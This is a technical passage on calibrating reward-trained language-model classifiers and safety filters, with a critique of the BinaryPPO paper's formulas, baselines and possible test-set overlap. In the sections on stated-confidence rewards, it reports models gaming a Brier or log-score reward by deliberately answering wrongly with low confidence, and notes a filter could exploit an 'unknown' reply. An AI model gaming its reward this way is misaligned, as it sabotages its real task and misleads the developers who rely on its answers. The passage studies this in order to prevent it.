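GRPO was about three points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on average, but its ECE was about twice as high. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, and GRPO was very close to this on the moderation tests, with an ECE of 11.3% and an error rate of 11.5% on OpenAI's data, and 15.3% and 15.4% on XSTest. As Yaldiz and colleagues conclude, GRPO's ECE fell during training mostly because more answers were right, while its confidence stayed near 1.

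For moderation, GRPO's accuracy advantage almost disappeared in the largest model. GRPO led by 0.7 points on OpenAI's data and trailed by 0.6 points on XSTest, but its ECE was still about two to three times as high.

Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the answer token coming after written reasoning. They sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, and the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of the responses. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The answer token therefore seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer.

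They argue that GRPO cannot improve calibration because the model produces no well-calibrated responses for it to reinforce. This is only part of the reason, since a match reward would not favour such responses even if the model produced them. They acknowledge in an appendix that GRPO would push a correctly calibrated probability of 0.7 upwards whenever the answer earned a reward.

The GRPO models reasoned before answering and the supervised models did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint on the test set, which may make both methods look slightly better than they are. They did not add any wrong labels.

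Their remedy changes the loss only on the answer token, and GRPO trains all the other tokens as usual. On the answer token, a cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.001 pushes the probability towards 1 if the answer is right and towards an even split between all the options if it is wrong. They chose an even split because a stronger penalty could make the final answer contradict the reasoning. As the last column shows, ECE fell on all four datasets while accuracy stayed close to GRPO's, though supervised fine-tuning still had a lower ECE on three of them.

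This loss has a built-in bias towards overconfidence. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and there are $K$ options, the average target is

$$q+\frac{1-q}{K}.$$

With two options and $q=0.7$, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.85. At the accuracies in the table, a model that reached this minimum would be overconfident by an average of about 5.6 points on OpenAI's moderation data and 7.3 points on XSTest. Much of the remaining error on these two datasets could therefore come from the loss's target. With two options, a developer could correct for this by replacing each probability $p$ with $2p-1$.

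### Answer probability and confidence after reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer token depends on the particular reasoning $z$ that it wrote. The policy's overall probability of the answer averages over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z).$$

Suppose a filter writes ten chains of reasoning about one message. Six end in "unsafe" and four in "safe", and the label token has a probability of 0.99 in each. Any single response looks almost certain, but the filter's overall probability of "unsafe" is only about 0.6. Averaging several sampled responses estimates this overall probability, which explains why averaging helped in the moderation study described earlier. However, the average only measures how consistent the filter is, and it can consistently give the wrong label.

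Instead of using token probabilities or sampling frequencies, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence after its answer, such as "80% confident". Damani and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer-token probabilities in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained with a match reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions about passages of text. Both were badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.37 for stated confidence and 0.36 for token probabilities. But the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 for separating right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence was no better than chance. On mathematics, the AUROC of the token probabilities was only 0.52. So overconfident token probabilities can still rank answers usefully on some tasks, and a developer can check this by measuring AUROC.

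### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained models to state their confidence accurately by adding a Brier score to the match reward. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$r=a-(c-a)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $q$, where the reward is $q-q(1-q)=q^2$. Since $q^2$ rises with $q$, the expected reward is highest overall when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that probability as its confidence.

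Some of the passages needed to answer the HotpotQA questions were removed to create real uncertainty. The table shows the results on these questions and the averages on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Match reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Match reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
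| Match reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that the model wrote before stating its confidence. Without this analysis, the ECE rose only to 0.09, while adding it to the model trained with a match reward lowered that model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, the calibration error averaged 0.21, which is still too large for a developer to treat the stated confidence as a probability.

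The total reward still has to include the match reward. With the Brier score alone, the expected reward at the best confidence is $-q(1-q)$, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns the maximum. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this reward gaming in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Training with only a Brier score or only a log score reduced accuracy to nearly zero on all four of their datasets.

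If the Brier penalty added to a match reward is too large, a model can game the reward on some questions. When the penalty has twice the weight of the match reward, the best expected reward is $q(2q-1)$, which is negative when $q$ is below 0.5, so the model earns more by deliberately answering wrongly. On modified HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. It fell to nearly zero on one mathematics dataset and hardly changed on another, so the amount of gaming cannot be reliably predicted from the incentive.

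A filter with two permitted answers has fewer opportunities to use this trick, because the better answer always has at least an even chance of being right. The filter could still use it by replying "unknown" if the grader treats that as an ordinary wrong answer. Tan and colleagues calculate that, with a match reward plus a log score of equal weight, deliberate errors increase the expected reward whenever $q$ is below about 0.65. The developer should therefore penalise any reply other than the two permitted answers.

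The training algorithm can also cancel the benefit of a proper score. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to answer with only a probability and rewarded them with the log-likelihood of the observed outcome. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a particular trait of a cell. Training with standard GRPO gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29, while PPO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation of the rewards gave about 0.04, with almost the same accuracy.

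Their formula for the advantage shows how this happens. Suppose the model's sampled predictions lie close to $p$, with a small spread $s$. The standard deviation of the rewards is about $s/p$ when the outcome is positive and $s/(1-p)$ when it is negative. Without the division, the average incentive to raise the prediction is

$$\frac{q}{p}-\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is zero at $p=q$. Dividing each term by its standard deviation changes this to $(2q-1)/s$, which stays positive whenever $q$ is above 0.5. GRPO's normalisation thus turns a proper score back into something like a match reward. In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, standard GRPO drove every prediction to the highest or lowest value available. Tan and colleagues left out the division in their experiments.

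Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and calibration conflict. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy has both, but Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two objectives pull the model in conflicting directions during training. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. These claims can both be true, because the proof concerns the best possible policy and doesn't address how easily training finds it. Calibration also depends on the starting model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models that initially state a narrow range of confidences explore too little during reward training, and that a supervised warm-up with a wider range improves calibration.

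Wrong labels affect all of these methods, because a proper scoring rule trains the model to state how often its answer matches the recorded label. The developer therefore has to correct the stated confidence for label noise, as with a supervised model's output.

### Separate outputs for probability

Models that write their confidence as text tend to use only a few values. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that reward-trained models that stated a number gave a developer only 10 to 22 usable thresholds. In one case, half of the answers to programming problems had the highest confidence value.

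Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and reads their relative probability after the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty:

$$c=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{high}\mid x,z)}{\pi_\theta(\text{high}\mid x,z)+\pi_\theta(\text{low}\mid x,z)}.$$

The probability that the answer is right is calculated in the same way as Llama Guard's score from "safe" and "unsafe". It is trained directly with squared error, without sampling. The target combines the answer's own correctness with the share of right answers in its group, which makes training steadier but pulls the confidence towards the model's average accuracy on the question.

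With Qwen3-8B on mathematics, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094 in the one run with complete figures. The averages over three runs were 70.6% and 0.199 for GRPO, 68.2% and 0.159 for the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, and 72.2% and 0.217 for DCPO. CREDO also produced 372 usable thresholds. It gives more weight to training examples where confidence and outcome disagree, which accounts for part of its accuracy. This weighting could be harmful on noisy labels, because a confident right answer with a wrong label would get more weight.

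*CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the label probability before the model writes anything, so the probability cannot simply copy the conclusion of the written reasoning. A small classification network calculates it from the model's internal state at the end of the input. This network is trained with cross-entropy while the main model learns to write an explanation and a label. Training only the classification network and the weights it shares with the main model left the model producing mostly gibberish after 11 passes through the data.

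Yoon and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital, its AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.858 for a much simpler neural network. For death within 90 days, the scores were 0.857 and 0.836. On a task that checked claims against clinical abstracts, the Llama model scored 0.946, while a majority vote over ten answers from the untrained model scored 0.938. These scores measure ranking, and the paper reports no ECE or Brier score, so the experiment does not show that the probabilities are calibrated. The paper also does not compare the model with one that had ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

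Another language model tries up to five times to write an explanation that ends in the recorded label, and the method discards the example if every attempt fails. This may remove some wrong labels, but any that remain come with an argument for the wrong answer. It also removes correct examples that are hard to explain, and Yoon and colleagues note that it shrank their already small rare class.

### Temperature scaling

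Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence after training. For a two-answer classifier, it divides the log-odds by a number $T$:

$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}=\frac1T\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The developer chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out messages. If answers at 0.98 are right only 70% of the time, a temperature of about 4.6 lowers them to 0.70. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. The method needs relatively little data because it fits only one number, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that it was often the most effective method as well as the simplest.

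The held-out labels need to be clean. Suppose the answers a model gives a probability of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, but 20% of the held-out labels are flipped at random. The answers then match the labels only 77% of the time, and the developer would choose a temperature of about 2.4, which lowers a well-calibrated probability of 0.95 to 0.77. The developer can use one part of the relabelled random sample described earlier to fit the temperature and must keep the other for the final test.

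A single temperature cannot correct every pattern of overconfidence. After training with an entropy bonus of 0.1, the log-odds are 4 for answers that are right 70% of the time and 8 for those that are right 90% of the time. The temperature that converts 4 to the correct probability of 0.70 converts 8 to 0.84 instead of 0.90. Training with a bonus of 0.472 would give the same two probabilities. Temperature scaling also leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot undo the shifts caused by unequal noise rates or resampling. Platt scaling can change a probability of 0.5 because it adds a constant to the scaled log-odds. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never decreases.

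Yaldiz and colleagues fitted both alternatives to their GRPO models using part of OpenAI's moderation data. On the rest, isotonic regression lowered the average ECE from 11.3% to 4.6%, close to the 4.2% for uncorrected supervised models. Platt scaling lowered it only to 8.2% and left the largest model's ECE unchanged. On XSTest, both methods lowered the average from 15.3% to about 8.5%. A developer who prefers GRPO's accuracy can therefore remove much of its calibration error with little computation.

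However, these figures do not show whether the corrected confidence helps to identify wrong answers. If a model gives nearly every answer a probability of almost 1, isotonic regression can lower ECE by assigning them all the average accuracy, like the constant 0.75 in the first example. Adjusting the probability alone cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one if both have the same probability. Groups of messages with different error patterns also need their own clean labels and adjustments, because a single curve cannot suit them all, just as a single noise rate could not in the earlier dialect example.

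## Testing a claimed win over supervised fine-tuning: BinaryPPO

BinaryPPO (Pandey and Jin, February 2026) appears to compare supervised and reward training directly, which the experiments with wrong labels did not do. Pandey and Jin argue that supervised fine-tuning often does badly when labels are noisy, imbalanced or sparse, and report that their reward-based method improves accuracy by 40 to 60 percentage points, reaching up to 99%. Theory gives little reason to expect so large a difference, since both objectives lead to the same decisions under symmetric noise if the model is flexible and has enough data.

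### The method and its datasets

For each input, the model samples one of two answers and receives a reward. The reward's size depends on the probability the model gave the answer, and its sign depends on whether the answer matches the recorded label. Pandey and Jin call this reward confidence-weighted and say it penalises uncertain or incorrect predictions. PPO then updates the model, using a value function as its baseline. The loss also has an entropy term and a cross-entropy term.

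Because of the cross-entropy term, BinaryPPO adds a reward to supervised fine-tuning instead of replacing it, and a gain could come from either part.

Pandey and Jin trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Three of their eight datasets concern unsafe content: JailbreakBench, Detect-Jailbreak and OpenAI's moderation dataset. The others cover film reviews (IMDB), yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), claim checking (FEVER), causal reasoning (CLadder) and scientific literature (SciRIFF).

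The BinaryPPO paper describes training as stable because the policy's entropy levelled off within seven passes through the data and the difference between successive policies levelled off within five. A policy that had learned to give the same answer to every input would show the same pattern, so stability is weak evidence of accuracy.

### The signs in the printed formulas

As printed, the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability, with a minus sign in front if the answer is wrong:

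$$r(a,\tilde y)=\begin{cases}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x) & \text{if } a=\tilde y,\\ -\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x) & \text{if } a\ne\tilde y.\end{cases}$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive. A matching answer therefore earns a negative reward and a wrong one earns a positive reward.

| | Answer had probability 0.9 | Answer had probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | −0.11 | −2.30 |
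| Does not match | +0.11 | +2.30 |

With these rewards, PPO would train the model to contradict the labels. The value baseline doesn't help, because it lowers or raises both rewards equally. If $p$ is the probability of the recorded label, the average push on that label's score is

$$p(1-p)\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big],$$

which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1. (PPO treats each reward as a fixed number when it computes the gradient.)

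The total loss reverses the direction again, because Pandey and Jin add the PPO objective, which is meant to be maximised, to a loss that training minimises. Minimising the objective with reversed rewards pushes the model towards the label, but minimising the cross-entropy term, with its printed sign, pushes the model away from it. Maximising the whole expression would swap these effects, so one term would still push against the label.

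The conflict would be serious if the terms had equal weight. When training minimises the loss, the reward term raises the label's probability $p$ with strength $-p(1-p)\log[p(1-p)]$, and the cross-entropy term lowers it with strength $1-p$. Ignoring clipping and entropy, the cross-entropy term is stronger whenever $p$ is below about 0.67, so training would reduce the probability of every label the model found difficult.

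These may be printing errors, and the formulas do not show what the experiments computed. Pandey and Jin link to their code, and anyone repeating the work should check the signs there first.

Even with the signs corrected, the reward would not fit its description, because it would penalise the most confident mistakes least. A matching answer would receive $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ and a wrong one $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$. A wrong answer given with a probability of 0.9 would therefore lose only 0.11, while one given with a probability of 0.1 would lose 2.30.

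This corrected reward could still be useful. Its average pull towards the label is 0.046 at $p=0.01$, 0.35 at $p=0.5$ and 0.046 at $p=0.99$. A wrong label on an easy message therefore pulls as hard as a correct label on a similar message, which preserves the expected reward's tolerance to symmetric noise. Hard cases have more influence than under the plain reward, because the pull at $p=0.01$ is 13% of the pull at $p=0.5$ instead of 4%. The cross-entropy term would undo much of this unless its weight were small, because its pull at $p=0.01$ is 0.99, more than 20 times as strong.

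A reward that does fit the description would be $+\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ for a match and $-\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ for a mistake, so that confident mistakes are penalised most. With two answers, the rewards for the right and wrong answer would always differ by $p+(1-p)=1$, the same as under the ordinary match reward. Weighting by confidence in this way would therefore change the variability of the updates but not their average.

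### Scores that a constant answer would match

The size of a gain depends on the baseline, and several reported scores are close to or below what a model could get by ignoring the input.

| Result in the BinaryPPO paper | Reported accuracy | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, IMDB | about 55% | 50% for a constant answer |
| Plain PPO with Qwen, BoolQ | 37.71% | 37.69% for always "no" |
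| BinaryPPO on shifted data, OpenAI moderation | 55.42% and 62.32% | 68.9% for always "safe" |

The clearest warning is the supervised baseline's score of 55% on IMDB film reviews. In the experiments described earlier, small networks trained from scratch reached about 88% on IMDB with clean labels. The task should be easy for a pretrained model with billions of parameters, so the low score suggests a fault in the supervised set-up. The learning rate might have been wrong, training might have been too short, or the answers might have been parsed incorrectly. BinaryPPO's 40-point gain over this baseline shows that it avoided the fault, but not that rewards are better than cross-entropy.

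The BoolQ results raise the same doubt. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that 62.31% of the training questions have the answer "yes". The BinaryPPO paper's BoolQ scores include 48.76% and 54.97%, both lower than a model would get by always answering "yes". Clark and colleagues got much higher scores with supervised training. Their best model trained only on BoolQ reached 69.6%, and BERT reached 80.4% when first trained on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

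Plain PPO's 37.71% is stranger. It corresponds to 3,555 right answers on BoolQ's 9,427 training questions, two more than a model would get by always answering "no". Reward training should push a model that cannot tell the questions apart towards "yes", the more common answer. A reversed reward, or a strong initial preference for "no" that training failed to overcome, would push it towards "no" instead. A program that read every unclear reply as "no" would also give the same score.

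Accuracy on some datasets fell to between 2% and 8% in the experiments without entropy regularisation, which also needs an explanation. With two possible answers, a model that is right 2% of the time has learned the task almost perfectly but gives the opposite answer, unless many of its replies are unreadable and count as wrong. Removing an entropy bonus should make a policy more certain, but it should not reverse its answers.

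A developer can distinguish these explanations by counting the unreadable replies and calculating AUROC from the probabilities of the two allowed words. An AUROC close to 0 would mean the answers are inverted. A high AUROC with low accuracy would suggest a problem with the threshold or with reading the replies.

### Were the test questions in the training data?

The BinaryPPO paper gives 9,427 as the number of BoolQ questions. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 9,427 questions in BoolQ's training split and 3,270 in its validation split. The reported scores suggest that the paper's figure is the size of its test set as well as its training set.

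BinaryPPO's reported score of 97.35% is impossible with 3,270 questions, because 3,183 right answers give 97.34% and 3,184 give 97.37%. The scores of 48.76% and 54.97% are also impossible with 3,270 questions, but all three are possible with 9,427. Holding out a tenth or a fifth of the training split as a test set would not explain all three scores either, since 48.76% is impossible with both sizes.

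This evidence is inconclusive because Pandey and Jin say they repeated all experiments several times. An average over several runs can take values that no single run can, so the scores could still come from the validation split. They do match the training split, so it is reasonable to suspect that the models were tested on the training questions. The individual predictions, or the number of right answers in each run, would show which split was used.

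The quality of BoolQ's labels is another clue. Clark and colleagues carefully relabelled 110 questions and agreed with the recorded answer on 90% of them. If the other labels are similarly accurate, a model that answered every question correctly would match about 90% of the recorded answers, but BinaryPPO matched 97.35%. A model that had trained on the test questions could score this high by memorising their labels. However, six of the eleven disagreements were debatable, and a sample of 110 leaves a wide margin of error, so this is suggestive at most.

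Pandey and Jin say they use the dataset creators' standard training and test splits unless they note otherwise. That is hard to apply to two of the safety datasets. *WildGuard* (2024), a paper about moderation tools, describes OpenAI's moderation data as an evaluation dataset of 1,680 prompts, the same number that the BinaryPPO paper lists. JailbreakBench's full set contains 100 misuse requests and 100 benign counterparts, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). BinaryPPO's results cover 200 JailbreakBench items, which leaves none for training unless the training examples came from elsewhere.

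The JailbreakBench task also doesn't match its description. Pandey and Jin say each label records whether a prompt bypassed a model's safety training, but the two groups in the set of 200 are harmful requests and harmless ones on similar topics. Recognising a harmful request is a different problem from predicting whether a model will comply with it.

To test performance on shifted data, Pandey and Jin created about 17,000 new CLadder examples with the dataset's own code. They checked that none of these came from the original test set. Overlap with the training set matters more, because BinaryPPO learned from it, but they do not report a check for that. They created the new examples without access to either set, but this doesn't rule out duplicates, because the same code can produce the same question twice.

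Accuracy on shifted data ranged from 50% to 87%, well below the best scores on the original datasets. Such a drop would be expected if the original tests included training examples, but it is also common when models are tested on unfamiliar data, so the drop alone does not identify the cause. Either way, the shifted results are a better guide to how the trained models would perform in use.

### Claims about noise, imbalance and calibration

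None of the experiments flips labels at a known rate. The datasets probably contain some errors, as BoolQ does, but the error rates and patterns are unknown and fixed within each task. The results therefore cannot show whether accuracy falls more slowly under BinaryPPO than under supervised fine-tuning as noise increases.

The datasets whose class balance is known are also at most mildly imbalanced. JailbreakBench is evenly split, and 38% of BoolQ's training answers are "no". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports 522 unsafe prompts out of 1,680 in OpenAI's moderation dataset, or 31%. Success on these datasets is little evidence of how well BinaryPPO would train a filter for threats that make up 5% of messages or less.

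Pandey and Jin also describe the resulting decisions as calibrated, but they report no calibration error. They report AUROC and AUPRC, which measure ranking. A good classifier can still be badly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* examined nine safety classifiers. One of them, WildGuard, had an F1 of 92.8% on prompts altered by jailbreak attacks, but its expected calibration error on the same prompts was 34.9%.

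On OpenAI's moderation data, which BinaryPPO also uses, the six prompt classifiers had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 9.0% and 33.8%. Measuring ECE requires no further training, so it would be easy to report for BinaryPPO and its supervised baseline.

Pandey and Jin also claim that BinaryPPO largely preserves models' existing behaviour. They tested the trained models on general benchmarks, including ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. Five Gemma models, each trained on a different dataset, all scored exactly 43.19%, and a Qwen model scored 56.81%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the Gemma models labelled every statement toxic and the Qwen model labelled every statement harmless, or the reverse. The tables give no scores for the models before training, so they do not show whether training caused this.

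### How the supervised set-up changes a comparison

A baseline can be weak without having an obvious fault. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated the common claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reward training generalises, and found that much of the difference came from the training examples.

One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model were trained on 3,981 positions, each labelled with a correct move. The training instructions always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". Some test instructions used other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. Both supervised models solved over 90% of puzzles with the familiar names and none with the new ones.

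To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" version of the test in which the instructions specified numbers but the program accepted only the original words. The supervised models solved 93% and 90% of these puzzles. They could still find the right moves, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

The researchers then trained new models on prompts that assigned four random words to the moves in each example. They also trained some models on both written reasoning and the answer. The table shows the share of puzzles that Qwen solved.

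| Training | Original commands | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| GRPO after brief supervised training | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

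When training uses only answers, GRPO appears far better than supervised fine-tuning on new commands. Varying the prompts reverses this result without changing the supervised loss. Varying the prompts does not help with harder puzzles, where written reasoning makes the larger difference.

Training on reasoning helped even more in the second task, where the model must combine playing-card values into an expression equal to 24. When the cards included numbers larger than any seen in training, Qwen solved 2% of the problems after training on answers only and 80% after training on reasoning. GRPO reached 69%. Someone who compared GRPO only with answer-only training would attribute its gain to the reward, although supervised fine-tuning on reasoning could match it.

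This study covers only two tasks and two models, so it does not prove that supervised fine-tuning is generally better. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had first trained with rewards, so the supervised models depended indirectly on reward training. The GRPO baseline may also have been weak. Llama trained with GRPO solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles with the original commands, while supervised training on answers reached 92%. Lin and colleagues include only one kind of reward training, so they do not show how much a better set-up would improve it.

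For a safety classifier, the equivalent of the "fake" test is to change the permitted words. A developer could ask for "1" if a message is safe and "0" if it is unsafe, then check whether the model still answers "safe" or "unsafe". A reply in the old words may be the right judgement in the wrong format. Counting it as an error would mix formatting failures with wrong judgements, which could easily account for a large gap between training methods.

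### A fair comparison

All versions should start from the same model and use the same prompts, labels and method of reading the answer. For a one-word classifier, the best method is to compare the probabilities of the two permitted words, so that every reply can be read. The following versions would separate the possible causes of a gain.

| Version | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, well tuned | A realistic supervised baseline |
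| Generalised cross-entropy or forward correction | The benefit of a supervised loss designed for noise |
| Exact expected reward | The reward objective without sampling |
| PPO or GRPO with the match reward | The effects of sampling and limited updates |
| BinaryPPO without its cross-entropy term | The effect of the confidence-weighted reward alone |
| Complete BinaryPPO | The combined method |

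If training on the exact expected reward worked as well as PPO, a developer could get the same benefit without a value function or sampled answers. If generalised cross-entropy also worked as well, the benefit would come from giving improbable labels less weight. If only the complete BinaryPPO showed a gain, the developer would still need to check how its reward and cross-entropy terms combine.

Differences in tuning can favour one method as much as differences in the loss. Each version therefore needs the same number of trials to choose its learning rate, training length and other settings. When positives are rare, the supervised versions should also get class weights or an adjusted cutoff, since a developer would use them in practice.

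The developer should choose the settings on validation data and use the test set only at the end. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer compares them on 200 messages. If their sampling errors were independent, the highest-scoring setting would appear about 4 points more accurate than it is. Settings tested on the same messages usually make some of the same errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. Lin and colleagues selected checkpoints by their average score on the reported tests, so their results may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

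Equal training also needs a definition. Lin and colleagues list 15 passes through the data for supervised training and 100 for GRPO, and a pass takes far more computing time when the model has to generate reasoning. Methods compared after the same number of updates can therefore have used very different amounts of computing time. A fair report would give accuracy at equal computing time and show whether each method was still improving when training stopped.

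The developer should add noise only to the training and validation labels. They could use flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%, then add a setting where errors cluster in one dialect or phrase. The flips should stay fixed throughout training, as real annotation errors do, and every method should receive the same wrong labels. Testing each noise setting with 50% and 5% positives would show whether imbalance changes the result.

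The comparison should separate better performance from better resistance to noise. Suppose supervised fine-tuning scores 92% with clean labels and 84% with noisy ones, while a reward method scores 97% and 89%. The reward method is better in both cases, but each method loses 8 points to noise. If the reward method instead scored 91% and 88%, it would be slightly worse with clean labels but much more resistant to noise, losing only 3 points.

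With six versions, four noise settings, two class balances and five random seeds, the experiment would need 240 training runs, plus tuning. That is feasible for classifiers that have 2 or 3 billion parameters and output one word. A developer with less compute could drop some noise settings, but should keep the clean condition and the tuned supervised baseline.

### How many test messages and runs?

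For an accuracy or recall of $s$ measured on $n$ independent messages, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 98% on 200 messages has a margin of error of about 2 points. The exact binomial interval, which is better this close to 100%, runs from about 95.0% to 99.5%. A recall of 80% measured on 50 unsafe messages has a margin of error of about 11 points, regardless of how many safe messages the test set contains.

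These margins are small compared with the gains claimed for BinaryPPO. A true difference of 40 points would be obvious with 50 test messages, so the main doubts about the paper concern its baselines and test data. Larger samples matter when measuring the differences of a few points that remain once both methods are well tuned.

Testing both methods on the same messages makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 messages, only the first method is right on 40, only the second is right on 20, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The first method leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. With separate test sets of 1,000 messages and accuracies of 92% and 90%, the margin would be about 2.5 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

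Rare classes still need a lot of clean data. A developer would need about 900 unsafe messages per method, with separate test sets, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in recall from 80% to 85%. With a shared test set, about 310 would be enough if the two methods disagreed on 10% of them. If 5% of messages are unsafe, finding 310 means relabelling about 6,200 random messages. Drawing extra messages labelled "unsafe" and weighting the results, as described earlier, would reduce the work.

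None of these calculations covers differences between training runs. In the earlier Yelp experiment, accuracy at 40% noise varied greatly with the random seed, and testing a single run on more messages would not have revealed that. If scores for each method vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs per method give a margin of about 1.5 points on the difference between their averages. Comparing how much accuracy the two methods lose to noise takes four sets of runs instead of two, which raises the margin to about 1.9 points. With a standard deviation of 3 points, that margin would be almost 6 points, and five seeds would be too few to establish a modest advantage.
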